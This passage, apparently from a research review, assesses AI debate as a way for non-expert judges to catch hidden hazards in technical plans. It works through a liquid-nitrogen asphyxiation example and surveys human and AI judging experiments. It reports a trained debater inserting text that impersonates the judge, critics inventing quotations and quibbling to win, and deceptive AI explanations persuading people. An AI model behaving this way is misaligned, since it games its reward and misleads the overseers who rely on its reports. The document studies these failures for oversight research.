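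For other claims, the judge can ask for a safe trial or a simulation. CDC staff could have kept the anthrax plates longer than 24 hours before moving the samples. Knight Capital could have run its new software with the flag set to "yes" on a copy of its eight servers not connected to the market. The judge doesn't need to understand bacterial spores or trading software to see growth on a plate or many unwanted orders. But the judge depends on someone else to design the trial properly, and some hazards are too dangerous to test even on a small scale.

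The judge has to take the remaining claims on trust. An attacker may claim, for example, that reactions of a certain kind tend to get out of control in large vessels, and there may be no table, formula or affordable experiment to confirm it. Whether the defender disputes the claim is then some evidence. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one of them falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to admitting that the claim is true. They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. A defender who doesn't dispute the claim about large vessels may also be admitting that it is true, but this works only if the defender knows the truth.

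More checks are not always better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because people misread tables and make arithmetic mistakes. If a true explanation passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all four of four checks only about 81% of the time.

The same work proposes that the reviewer reject a claim by default if the checks run out before there is enough evidence. This default stops a hazardous plan if the judge is reviewing the claim "this plan is safe", but lets it through if the claim is "this step is dangerous".

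### Ten litres of liquid nitrogen

Suppose one step in a plan is to store 10 litres of liquid nitrogen in a closed, unventilated room of 20 cubic metres, about the size of a large walk-in cupboard. The attacker highlights this step. The defender replies that nitrogen is not poisonous and makes up 78% of the air. Both statements are true, and a judge without training might well be satisfied.

The attacker then explains the hazard. Liquid nitrogen boils at −196°C and expands greatly as it turns into gas. If the flask tips over or fails, the gas will push much of the air out of the room, and anyone inside will have too little oxygen. The gas has no colour, taste or smell to warn them. The plan has no vent or oxygen alarm. The attacker adds that the warning would be wrong if the oxygen stayed above the published safety limit even after all the nitrogen had evaporated.

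The judge looks up the expansion ratio. AIHA (2024), the American Industrial Hygiene Association, gives approximately 1 to 700, so 10 litres of liquid become about 7,000 litres of gas, or 7 cubic metres. If the same volume of air leaves the room, 13 cubic metres remain, and about 21% of that is oxygen:

oxygen level = 21% × (20 − 7) ÷ 20 ≈ 13.7%

The judge can check the formula without relying on the attacker, because it appears in the University of York's *Assessment of ventilation requirements* and in Done's (2024) guidance for a British research council, *Calculations of Oxygen Levels Following Sudden Release and Normal Evaporation of Nitrogen*. The judge can also repeat the calculation online with the University of Cambridge's *Gas and Oxygen Depletion Calculator*. Published expansion ratios range from 680 to about 700, but this changes the answer by only about 0.2 percentage points.

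The judge can now compare 13.7% with the limit. OSHA (2024), the US workplace safety regulator, defines air with less than 19.5% oxygen as oxygen-deficient and requires employers to treat it as immediately dangerous to life and health. The letter restating this rule also mentions a limit of 18%, which an Air Force engineer attributed to a standard for refrigeration systems. OSHA would not confirm that figure, but the judge doesn't have to choose between the limits because 13.7% is far below both.

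The judge might still wonder whether regulators set these limits very cautiously. In 2007, a company asked OSHA to accept about 13% oxygen at sea level as safe if the employer could keep it steady. OSHA (2007) refused because some workers would have no margin of safety and the effects could appear without warning. It cited evidence that even people at rest breathe faster and think less clearly at oxygen levels between 12% and 16%.

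If the flask had held one litre instead of ten, the same calculation would have given 20.3%, and the judge should have rejected the warning.

The sum is crude, and the judge should ask whether it overstates or understates the danger. It assumes that the nitrogen drives out air without mixing with it. If the two mixed continuously and some nitrogen escaped with the air, the oxygen level would be about 14.8%, which is still too low. But cold nitrogen is heavier than air and tends to stay near the floor, so Done counts only the lowest two metres of the room. With a ceiling at 2.5 metres, that leaves 16 cubic metres, and the oxygen level falls to about 11.8%. Furniture would lower it further, because it leaves less air in the room. The University of Cambridge's *Reduced Oxygen Atmospheres* (2020) warns that people can suddenly lose consciousness below 12%.

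The judge can also compare the calculation with a real accident. In January 2021, liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and formed a cloud four to five feet high. Six workers died. CSB (2023) found that the company had installed no air monitoring or alarm in the freezer room, and that at least 14 employees entered the room or the surrounding area to investigate or help colleagues. The plant's freezer was a much larger source of nitrogen than a 10-litre flask, so the accident doesn't show how likely a death would be in the small room. But it confirms the mechanism and the danger of leaving out the alarm.

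### The defender's reply

The defender's best answer is that a flask in good condition loses its nitrogen slowly. The University of York gives an example of six 25-litre vessels in a room of 33.6 cubic metres, where natural ventilation replaces half the air every hour. Normal evaporation lowers the oxygen only from 21% to 20.8%. But when a pressurised 100-litre vessel suddenly empties into a room of 140 cubic metres, the oxygen falls to 10.7%.

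The dispute is now about whether the flask could empty quickly. The University of Cambridge's list of events to consider includes tipped vessels and failed valves, so the judge can confirm that it could. It is harder to establish how likely that is. The judge might ask for the flask's inspection record and whether anyone will carry it through a doorway, but may have to take the rest on trust.

Next, the defender offers to add a vent. For slow evaporation this helps, since the extra nitrogen in the air is roughly

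C = L ÷ (V × n)

where *L* is the gas released per hour, *V* the volume of the room and *n* the number of times per hour that fresh air replaces the air in it. Doubling the ventilation halves the build-up. The formula also shows why the original plan was poor, because in a room with no ventilation *n* is zero and the nitrogen simply accumulates.

A vent helps much less with a sudden spill. Cambridge recommends at least six to eight air changes an hour for laboratories. At six changes, if the air mixes evenly, oxygen takes about 16 minutes to rise from 13.7% to 19.5%. Anyone who is in the room when the flask fails, or who walks in a minute later, is still in danger.

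The judge should also ask where the vent is and whether it works. For cold nitrogen, the vent should normally be near the floor. Cambridge tells its staff never to assume that a room has mechanical ventilation or that it is running, and reports that a ventilation failure contributed directly to at least one death in a research laboratory. If a risk assessment relies on the ventilation, British rules require an inspection at least once a year, with recorded airflow measurements. A judge who knows nothing about ventilation can ask for that record and for an indicator at the door that shows whether the fan is on.

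Finally, the defender offers an oxygen alarm. An alarm doesn't remove gas, so the judge needs to know what people will do when it sounds. It should have displays both inside and outside the room, because someone who has to open the door to read it may already be breathing low-oxygen air. It also needs regular calibration and a battery in case the power fails. Cambridge usually places sensors for liquid nitrogen between half a metre and one metre above the floor. A portable alarm protects people only if they have it with them.

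The defender may present the vent and the alarm as alternatives. Cambridge requires both if an accident could take the oxygen below 18%, and the judge has already calculated that it could. The judge can therefore reject a plan that adds only one, or ask the defender to use a smaller flask. With one litre, the oxygen would stay above 20% even under Done's stricter assumptions about height.

### How little of a debate the judge has to read

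The nitrogen plan might have two hundred steps, but the judge needed only a few lines of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a debate can reduce what a judge reads. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that a judge must inspect to reach the right answer whenever the honest debater argues as well as possible. The bits may come from the data in the question or from the debaters' messages. The debaters can write as much as they like, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

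Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a long calculation made up of gates, simple operations that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One debater writes down the result of every gate. The other either accepts the calculation or points to a gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's type, inputs and result, and checks them against the rule for that type.

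In a calculation with about a million gates (2<sup>20</sup>), identifying the disputed gate takes 20 bits. Its result and two inputs add three more, so the judge reads 23 bits instead of repeating a million operations. A calculation with *s* gates requires at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, so one a million times longer would require at most 43.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result. If a problem can be settled by any debate whose length and judging time grow only polynomially with the input, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This is close to the minimum, because a question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of its input requires the judge to read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely lowers this minimum.

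An opponent who knows where to look reduces how much the judge has to check. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organiser checks a conference schedule against requirements picked at random. If one of 20 requirements conflicts with the schedule, the organiser has to check 18 to have a 90% chance of finding it. If an opponent has already found the conflict and points it out, the organiser only has to check that one.

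But the theory assumes that the judge can evaluate whatever the opponent points to. Anyone can learn to check an AND gate in a minute, and everyone in the debate knows in advance how the gates fit together. A laboratory plan has no such circuit, and the judge can read a disputed line such as "this mixture is stable overnight" and still have no idea whether it is true. The nitrogen dispute worked because the attacker could replace "this room is dangerous" with a ratio, a volume and a limit, each of which the judge could look up or calculate.

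The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters are limited, when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't see, or when some steps require a human value judgement. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that the difficulty would arise because experts often reason with concepts in ways that nobody has formalised, which leaves the judge with no mechanical procedure to check.

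Lechner and colleagues question whether computing power is the right focus. They think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world than from faster calculation. If so, the hardest hazards to judge will be those that depend on a fact missing from every reference. The judge will then need a trial or will have to trust the debater, however short the debate is.

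## Experiments on debate and explanation with non-expert judges

In the first successful tests of debate, the debaters could see text that the judge could not. In the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, people argued both sides, and most of them came from a university debating team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but there was no difference when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found that AI debaters could help both human and AI judges with the same kind of hidden text. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues described earlier, most of debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone disappeared when the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Someone reviewing a technical plan can also see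 the whole text, so these weaker results are more relevant to plan review.

### Unfamiliar science without a reference book

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research and lost interest after deciding they weren't viable.

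Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy version, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the judge could ask it questions. The judges were volunteers paid through an online platform, and the rules barred them from using the internet, books or chatbots.

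The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Among the people who read a debate and then answered on the same point, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people moving from the false statement to the true one and four moving the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy version, who read only one side's arguments, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a net loss of two people. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than debate produced (58 to 68).

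The improvement after debate is probably real. The debate group started unusually low compared with the consultancy group, which was right about half the time before it heard anything, and a group that scores badly through bad luck tends to do better the second time. But if the judges had merely guessed again, they would have made about two harmful changes for every three helpful ones, whereas they made four harmful changes and 19 helpful ones.

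The size of debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance with groups this small.

### How far 57.6% is from dependable

After a debate, the judges were right about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were only 92 judges, their true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 47% and 68%. The data are therefore good evidence that debate raised accuracy above 41.3%, but weak evidence that it left the judges better than chance.

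Such a verdict would add little to a safety review, as the odds calculation used earlier for highlights shows. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time on both dangerous and safe plans, a verdict of "dangerous" multiplies the odds that a plan is dangerous by 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or about 1.36. A passed check in the earlier example multiplied the odds by eight. If 2% of plans are dangerous, the verdict raises the chance that this one is dangerous to 2.7%.

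Adding judges helps a little. Carro and colleagues put the results of judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 62.5% of the 72 groups, and in 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If judges made mistakes independently and each was right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote would need more than a hundred of them to reach 95% accuracy. In practice their mistakes would not be independent, because all the judges read the same arguments and a misleading one will fool many of them at once.

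The judges' confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion experiments, they were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or higher. A review process could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. But the judges were that confident in only 27.6% of their verdicts, so the expert would still review most of them, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

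Judges could plausibly do better than this, because the rules stopped them from checking anything, and checking is the main thing a non-expert can do with a hazard explanation. In the first round of the debate on supersonic flight, the honest debater said that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who was allowed to use an encyclopaedia could have quickly settled the matter.

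Real plans would probably also be harder to judge. The judges compared two short statements, one of which was always true. In a plan with two hundred steps, the attacker may attack the wrong step, or there may be nothing wrong with any of them. The researchers acknowledge that their task was structurally simple and that no subject expert checked the statements.

### Debaters who cite sources

Judges scored higher in an earlier experiment that gave them more information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either copy. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream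 views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Together they completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. Consultancy was most harmful when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of those judges changed their minds. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

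Debate also improved the sceptics' accuracy, from 62.0% to 69.0%. But consultancy helped them too, and the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

The higher final score may not be due to the sources, because the topic was also much more familiar, the judges could ask questions, and they started from a better position than Carro's judges. Debate produced a smaller improvement here, about 7 points compared with 16 in Carro's experiment.

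The judges' confidence remained a poor guide to the truth. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

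### When AI models do the judging

Much of the training that debate is meant for would use AI judges, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same science debates to several AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

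One explanation is that the AI judges had already seen most of the facts in training, so the debates taught them little. The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit from the debates, and Gemma too weak to follow them. They call this explanation tentative, and it doesn't explain why people, who probably knew the least, gained the most.

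Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem, and going from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, an outnumbered judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels made up of different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to switch to the right answer than to give it up. This supports the earlier suggestion to use models from different companies, but these panels also had more varied personas, and the researchers cannot separate the two effects.

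Elasky and colleagues give a more specific account of when debate helps, based on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and an equally strong critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, just as the attacker may stay silent when a plan is safe. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution.

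They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For each type of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", it combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For each type of verdict, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of cases of that type that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a judge who approves every solution scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

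Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings, although one of these gains shrank to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. These were the only pairings in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge kept checking solutions itself. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

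The improvement came mainly from a drop in the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions hardly changed. This is encouraging for safety, because approving a wrong solution is the error that lets a dangerous plan through. The pattern also suggests that the critics did more than make judges suspicious. On a programming problem, for example, a critic could name an input for which the program gave the wrong output, and the judge could work through it.

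A single critique gave most of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later replies, the judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Oversight would take much less work if a critic had to write only one critique.

The same may not be true of technical plans. A programming problem contains everything the judge needs to test the criticism, so the proposer's reply adds little. But in the dispute over liquid nitrogen, the judge needed the defender's replies about normal evaporation and the vent to learn that the real question was whether the flask could empty suddenly. The experiment also measured only the accuracy of verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether later replies are useful in training.

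Code and logic puzzles test a lack of skill rather than knowledge, since a judge with enough time could trace the program line by line. The judges were also all AI models. Before anyone relies on debate in a new field, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For hazards, that test would need plans that experts have already assessed.

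### Research that made people more confident

People can research a question and still reach the wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelance workers in Britain 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a little-known artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After researching online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

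GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants answered 74% correctly after about 16 hours of research each, so they would have done just as well by copying GPT-4's answers.

Half the participants also received six research suggestions per question, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. This group scored 73%, which was no better. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A model that has misunderstood a question is not well placed to suggest where its mistake might be, while an opposing debater at least has an incentive to look for it.

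More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, people's confidence rose after they read its answer and rose again after they researched the question. The increase was smaller than for correct answers, so the research was somewhat informative. But many participants treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

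People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose that 25% of the answers are wrong, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should lower the chance of an error from 25% to about 19%. But searches that expose an error should reduce confidence sharply, so if people correctly weigh what they find, their average confidence in the wrong answers should go down, whereas here it went up.

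A judge reviewing the laboratory plan could easily make the same mistake. Someone who searches for "is it safe to store liquids in capped bottles" will find much reassurance but nothing about the two ingredients that react. A hazard explanation would identify those ingredients and the table to check. Recchia and colleagues did not test this kind of explanation in their main experiment, because nobody argued against GPT-4's answer.

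People came closer to matching the model's accuracy in a smaller preliminary experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with the older GPT-3.5. Half of them also read one AI-written argument for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments scored 73%, those who didn't scored 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. The arguments may have helped, but they did not make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to check.

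### Whether people were judging or deferring

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people chatted with an unreliable model before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. They scored higher than either the model alone or people without it. This gave researchers reason to expect that non-experts could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

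Recchia and colleagues examined the records of these conversations and offered a less hopeful explanation. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. On exam questions from many subjects, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best.

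This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose each question has four options, and a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring 55% alone. Suppose the model gets 60% right on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they score 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%.

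The message counts don't prove that this is what happened, because people may have talked for longer about harder questions. The same records included a second task, with questions about a long story that participants had no time to finish. Few of them could have known the answers in advance, so the strategy would have been useless. The number of messages made no difference on that task, which fits the explanation but doesn't rule out the possibility that harder questions led to longer conversations.

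If Recchia and colleagues are right, we can learn very little about dangerous plans from the result. A judge who lacks expertise knows few or none of the answers and would defer to the AI on almost every step. The judge would then be only as accurate as the AI and would provide no oversight.

The possibility that judges will defer to the AI also affects which comparison is fair. In the consultancies that Carro and Rahman ran, the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score about 50%. In open consultancy, the AI chooses its own answer, as an ordinary assistant does, and always agreeing with a good AI is hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with a frontier model. Elasky and colleagues did beat it in three pairings, but with AI judges.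 The easier comparison is still useful because people need a method that works when the AI is mistaken or dishonest, and an experiment with a mostly honest model provides little evidence about that.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If people rely too heavily on an AI's conclusions, one remedy is to show them only its evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by the AI system Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

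Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and people did better. The researchers left these sentences to people and varied how much of the AI's work each group could see.

People without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, people did very well if the AI was right, reaching 86% in one version, but worse than unaided people if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone helped people when the AI had reached the right verdict and did no harm when it hadn't.

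In one version, which resembled a very short debate, people saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided the excessive trust that a single case produced, but it didn't improve accuracy, and the researchers think people may have ignored both sides. It was a weak test of debate because the two cases didn't answer each other. It still suggests that two opposing explanations can fail to help a reader if neither gives a reason to prefer it.

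In a later round, after the participants had practised, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. On the difficult ones, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that suits beginners may hinder more experienced judges, so an experiment with new judges may not predict how they will do once they have had practice.

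For hazard explanations, the results favour giving the judge references to open and calculations to repeat, with less emphasis on the debater's opinion. A quotation often shows directly whether a sentence is accurate, but a line in a table of incompatible chemicals doesn't help a judge who doesn't realise that both chemicals are in the bottle, so the debater still has to include some reasoning. The reasoning that closes an expertise gap may therefore also make people trust the AI too much. Jain and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because checking most of their sentences depended more on looking up information than on having expertise.

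### A test with hidden hazards

In the studies described here, judges chose between statements, checked facts or assessed solutions to puzzles. None of the studies asked non-experts to judge a realistic plan with a hidden hazard. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a flaw in an experiment's design, but they say they haven't tested this.

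Researchers could build the plans for such a test from published accident reports and safety guidance, so they would not need any secret or dangerous information. They could pair each dangerous plan with a safe version that differs in one detail. For example, the dangerous version might store ten litres of liquid nitrogen in the small room instead of one, or seal the leftover mixture with an airtight cap instead of a vented one. Because the two versions look almost identical, a judge couldn't pass by reacting to alarming words. The researchers would have to change names and places so that nobody recognises a famous accident, and ask the judges afterwards whether they recognised one.

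At least three specialists in the relevant field would label each plan without seeing the debaters' arguments. Plans they disagree on should go into a separate group. Leaving them out would make the test easier than real reviews, where some risks are matters of judgement.

The researchers would then assign judges at random to one of four conditions:

| What the judge sees | What it would show |
|---|---|
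| The plan alone | How often non-experts notice the hazard unaided |
| The plan with a highlight | Whether knowing where to look is enough |
| The plan with a highlight and a hazard explanation | Whether a reason makes up for missing expertise |
| The same, with a rebuttal from the defender | Whether opposition helps the judge reject false warnings |

The safe plans need highlights and explanations too, written by an attacker that is trying to win. Otherwise the judge could learn that any plan with a warning is dangerous. Every judge should have the same references and amount of time, including those who see only the plan. If only the judges with explanations could use a reference book, nobody could tell whether the explanations or the book had helped.

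The results should include both error rates: the share of dangerous plans that judges approve and the share of safe plans that they reject. Overall accuracy can hide a bad trade-off between them. Suppose judges reject 50% of dangerous plans and 20% of safe ones when shown a highlight, but 80% and 50% when given an explanation. If half the plans are dangerous, accuracy is 65% in both cases. But a rejection multiplies the odds that a plan is dangerous by 2.5 with the highlight and by only 1.6 with the explanation. The explanations would have made judges more cautious but no better at telling dangerous plans from safe ones.

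The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. It would need about 150 judgments of dangerous plans in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share that judges catch. An equal number of judgments of safe plans would bring the total to 1,200. If each person reviewed several plans, the experiment would need more judgments, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

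A follow-up question would help to show whether a judge understood the explanation or just deferred to the attacker. After a judge rejects the plan with ten litres of nitrogen, the researchers could change the amount to one litre and ask again, without any new argument from the debaters. A judge who followed the explanation can repeat the calculation, get about 20% oxygen and approve the plan, while one who simply believed the attacker has no reason to change the verdict.

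## Wrong explanations, false alarms and arguments too hard to check

The defender of a plan may argue wrongly that a dangerous step is safe, and an attacker can raise the alarm over a harmless one. Either side can also produce an argument so long that nobody finds the mistake in it. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Fluent reassurance

The defender of the capped bottle can make its case without lying. It can say that laboratories keep liquids in capped bottles every day, that the bottle is a standard model and that the technician has done this for years. All of this may be true, and a judge who knows no chemistry has no obvious reason to doubt that the capped bottle is safe.

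In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the presentation of a case can sway human judges when the evidence stays the same. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models argue over two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. In most versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit weaknesses in human judgment, doing so equally often for the true and the false accusation. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for the right answer.

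The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is relative to a neutral debate, so switching the manipulation from one side to the other would move verdicts by about 17 points. None of the four techniques had a significant effect alone, probably because too few people saw each one.

Ordinary arguments would probably have less effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by rewarding whatever persuades the judge. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using the manipulation, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

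Judges may also barely read a reassuring explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then chose again. They spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with their first choice as on one that disagreed. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation that agreed with what everyone had chosen, and 87% of participants missed it. A judge who already thinks a capped bottle is ordinary agrees with the defender from the start and will probably skim the defence.

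When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. These figures combine participants who saw no explanation with those who saw one of three kinds. Written explanations were the most persuasive. Among participants with no experience of AI, they were almost as persuasive for wrong answers (73.3%) as for right ones (76.7%). This analysis was exploratory and the group was small, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

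Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of a bare verdict in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after hearing from GPT-3, a model now long out of date. Being told that a false headline was true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because people who were already right had less reason to change their ratings.

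Some of the false explanations would not have supported their conclusion even if every statement in them had been true. These raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than the others did, but the flaw made no significant difference when the AI called a true headline false.

A judge can look for this flaw without knowing any chemistry, by asking whether the step could still be dangerous if everything the defender said were true. In the bottle example it could, because the defender has described bottles in general and said nothing about what is in this one. The argument from T2's 174 earlier batches fails the same test, because those batches show only that the cooling had worked so far. The judge can then ask for claims about this particular mixture.

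A defender that expects the question will learn to supply such claims, and some of them may be false. The judge then has to check them against references and calculations, as in the dispute over liquid nitrogen. Liu and colleagues found some indirect support for relying on evidence. Participants whose written reasons concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But those participants may have been more careful in general, and nobody has tested whether telling judges to concentrate on evidence would help.

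Training is likely to make reassurance more misleading. Kenton and colleagues think that learning to exploit the judge's errors is "probably the default result" of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players. In their runs without a critic, the generator learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

Adding a critic and a word limit prevented this with the normal judge, but only partly with a weaker one, which had its private reasoning turned off and its answers limited to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level. The replies also contained capital letters and accusations, so the improvement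 did not come from the debaters being more honest.

### The cost of false alarms

An attacker can make almost any step sound dangerous by telling the truth selectively. In 1997 an American schoolboy, Nathan Zohner, told 50 classmates that "dihydrogen monoxide" can kill people who inhale it and speeds up the rusting of metal, without telling them that it is water. Forty-three of them voted to ban it. An attacker could likewise say truthfully that wiping a laboratory bench with alcohol spreads a flammable liquid, or that an autoclave, which sterilises equipment, holds hot steam under pressure, and leave out the routine precautions that control both hazards.

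Stopping a safe plan might cost an afternoon, or it might delay a medicine by a year. Let *c* be the cost of stopping a safe plan, *h* the cost of letting a dangerous one through, and *p* the chance that this plan is dangerous. Stopping it is the better choice if

p × h > (1 − p) × c

In the earlier example, if the attacker had to object to every plan, a warning that passed the judge's checks meant a 14% chance of danger. Stopping the plan is then worthwhile only if the harm would be at least six times as bad as the delay. If the attacker could stay silent, the chance was 75%, and stopping is worthwhile even if the harm would be only a third as bad as the delay.

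The formula treats each plan separately, which understates the damage. People who receive false warnings every day tend to stop acting on warnings. Some blocked plans may also be safety measures. For example, someone has to enter the nitrogen store to replace a broken oxygen alarm, and an attacker could truthfully object that the room has no working alarm.

Telling the critic to be fair doesn't solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues' standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but its reward rose with every vote against the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. It had learned to quibble over the wording of questions, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Critics told to attack as strongly as possible ended up behaving the same way.

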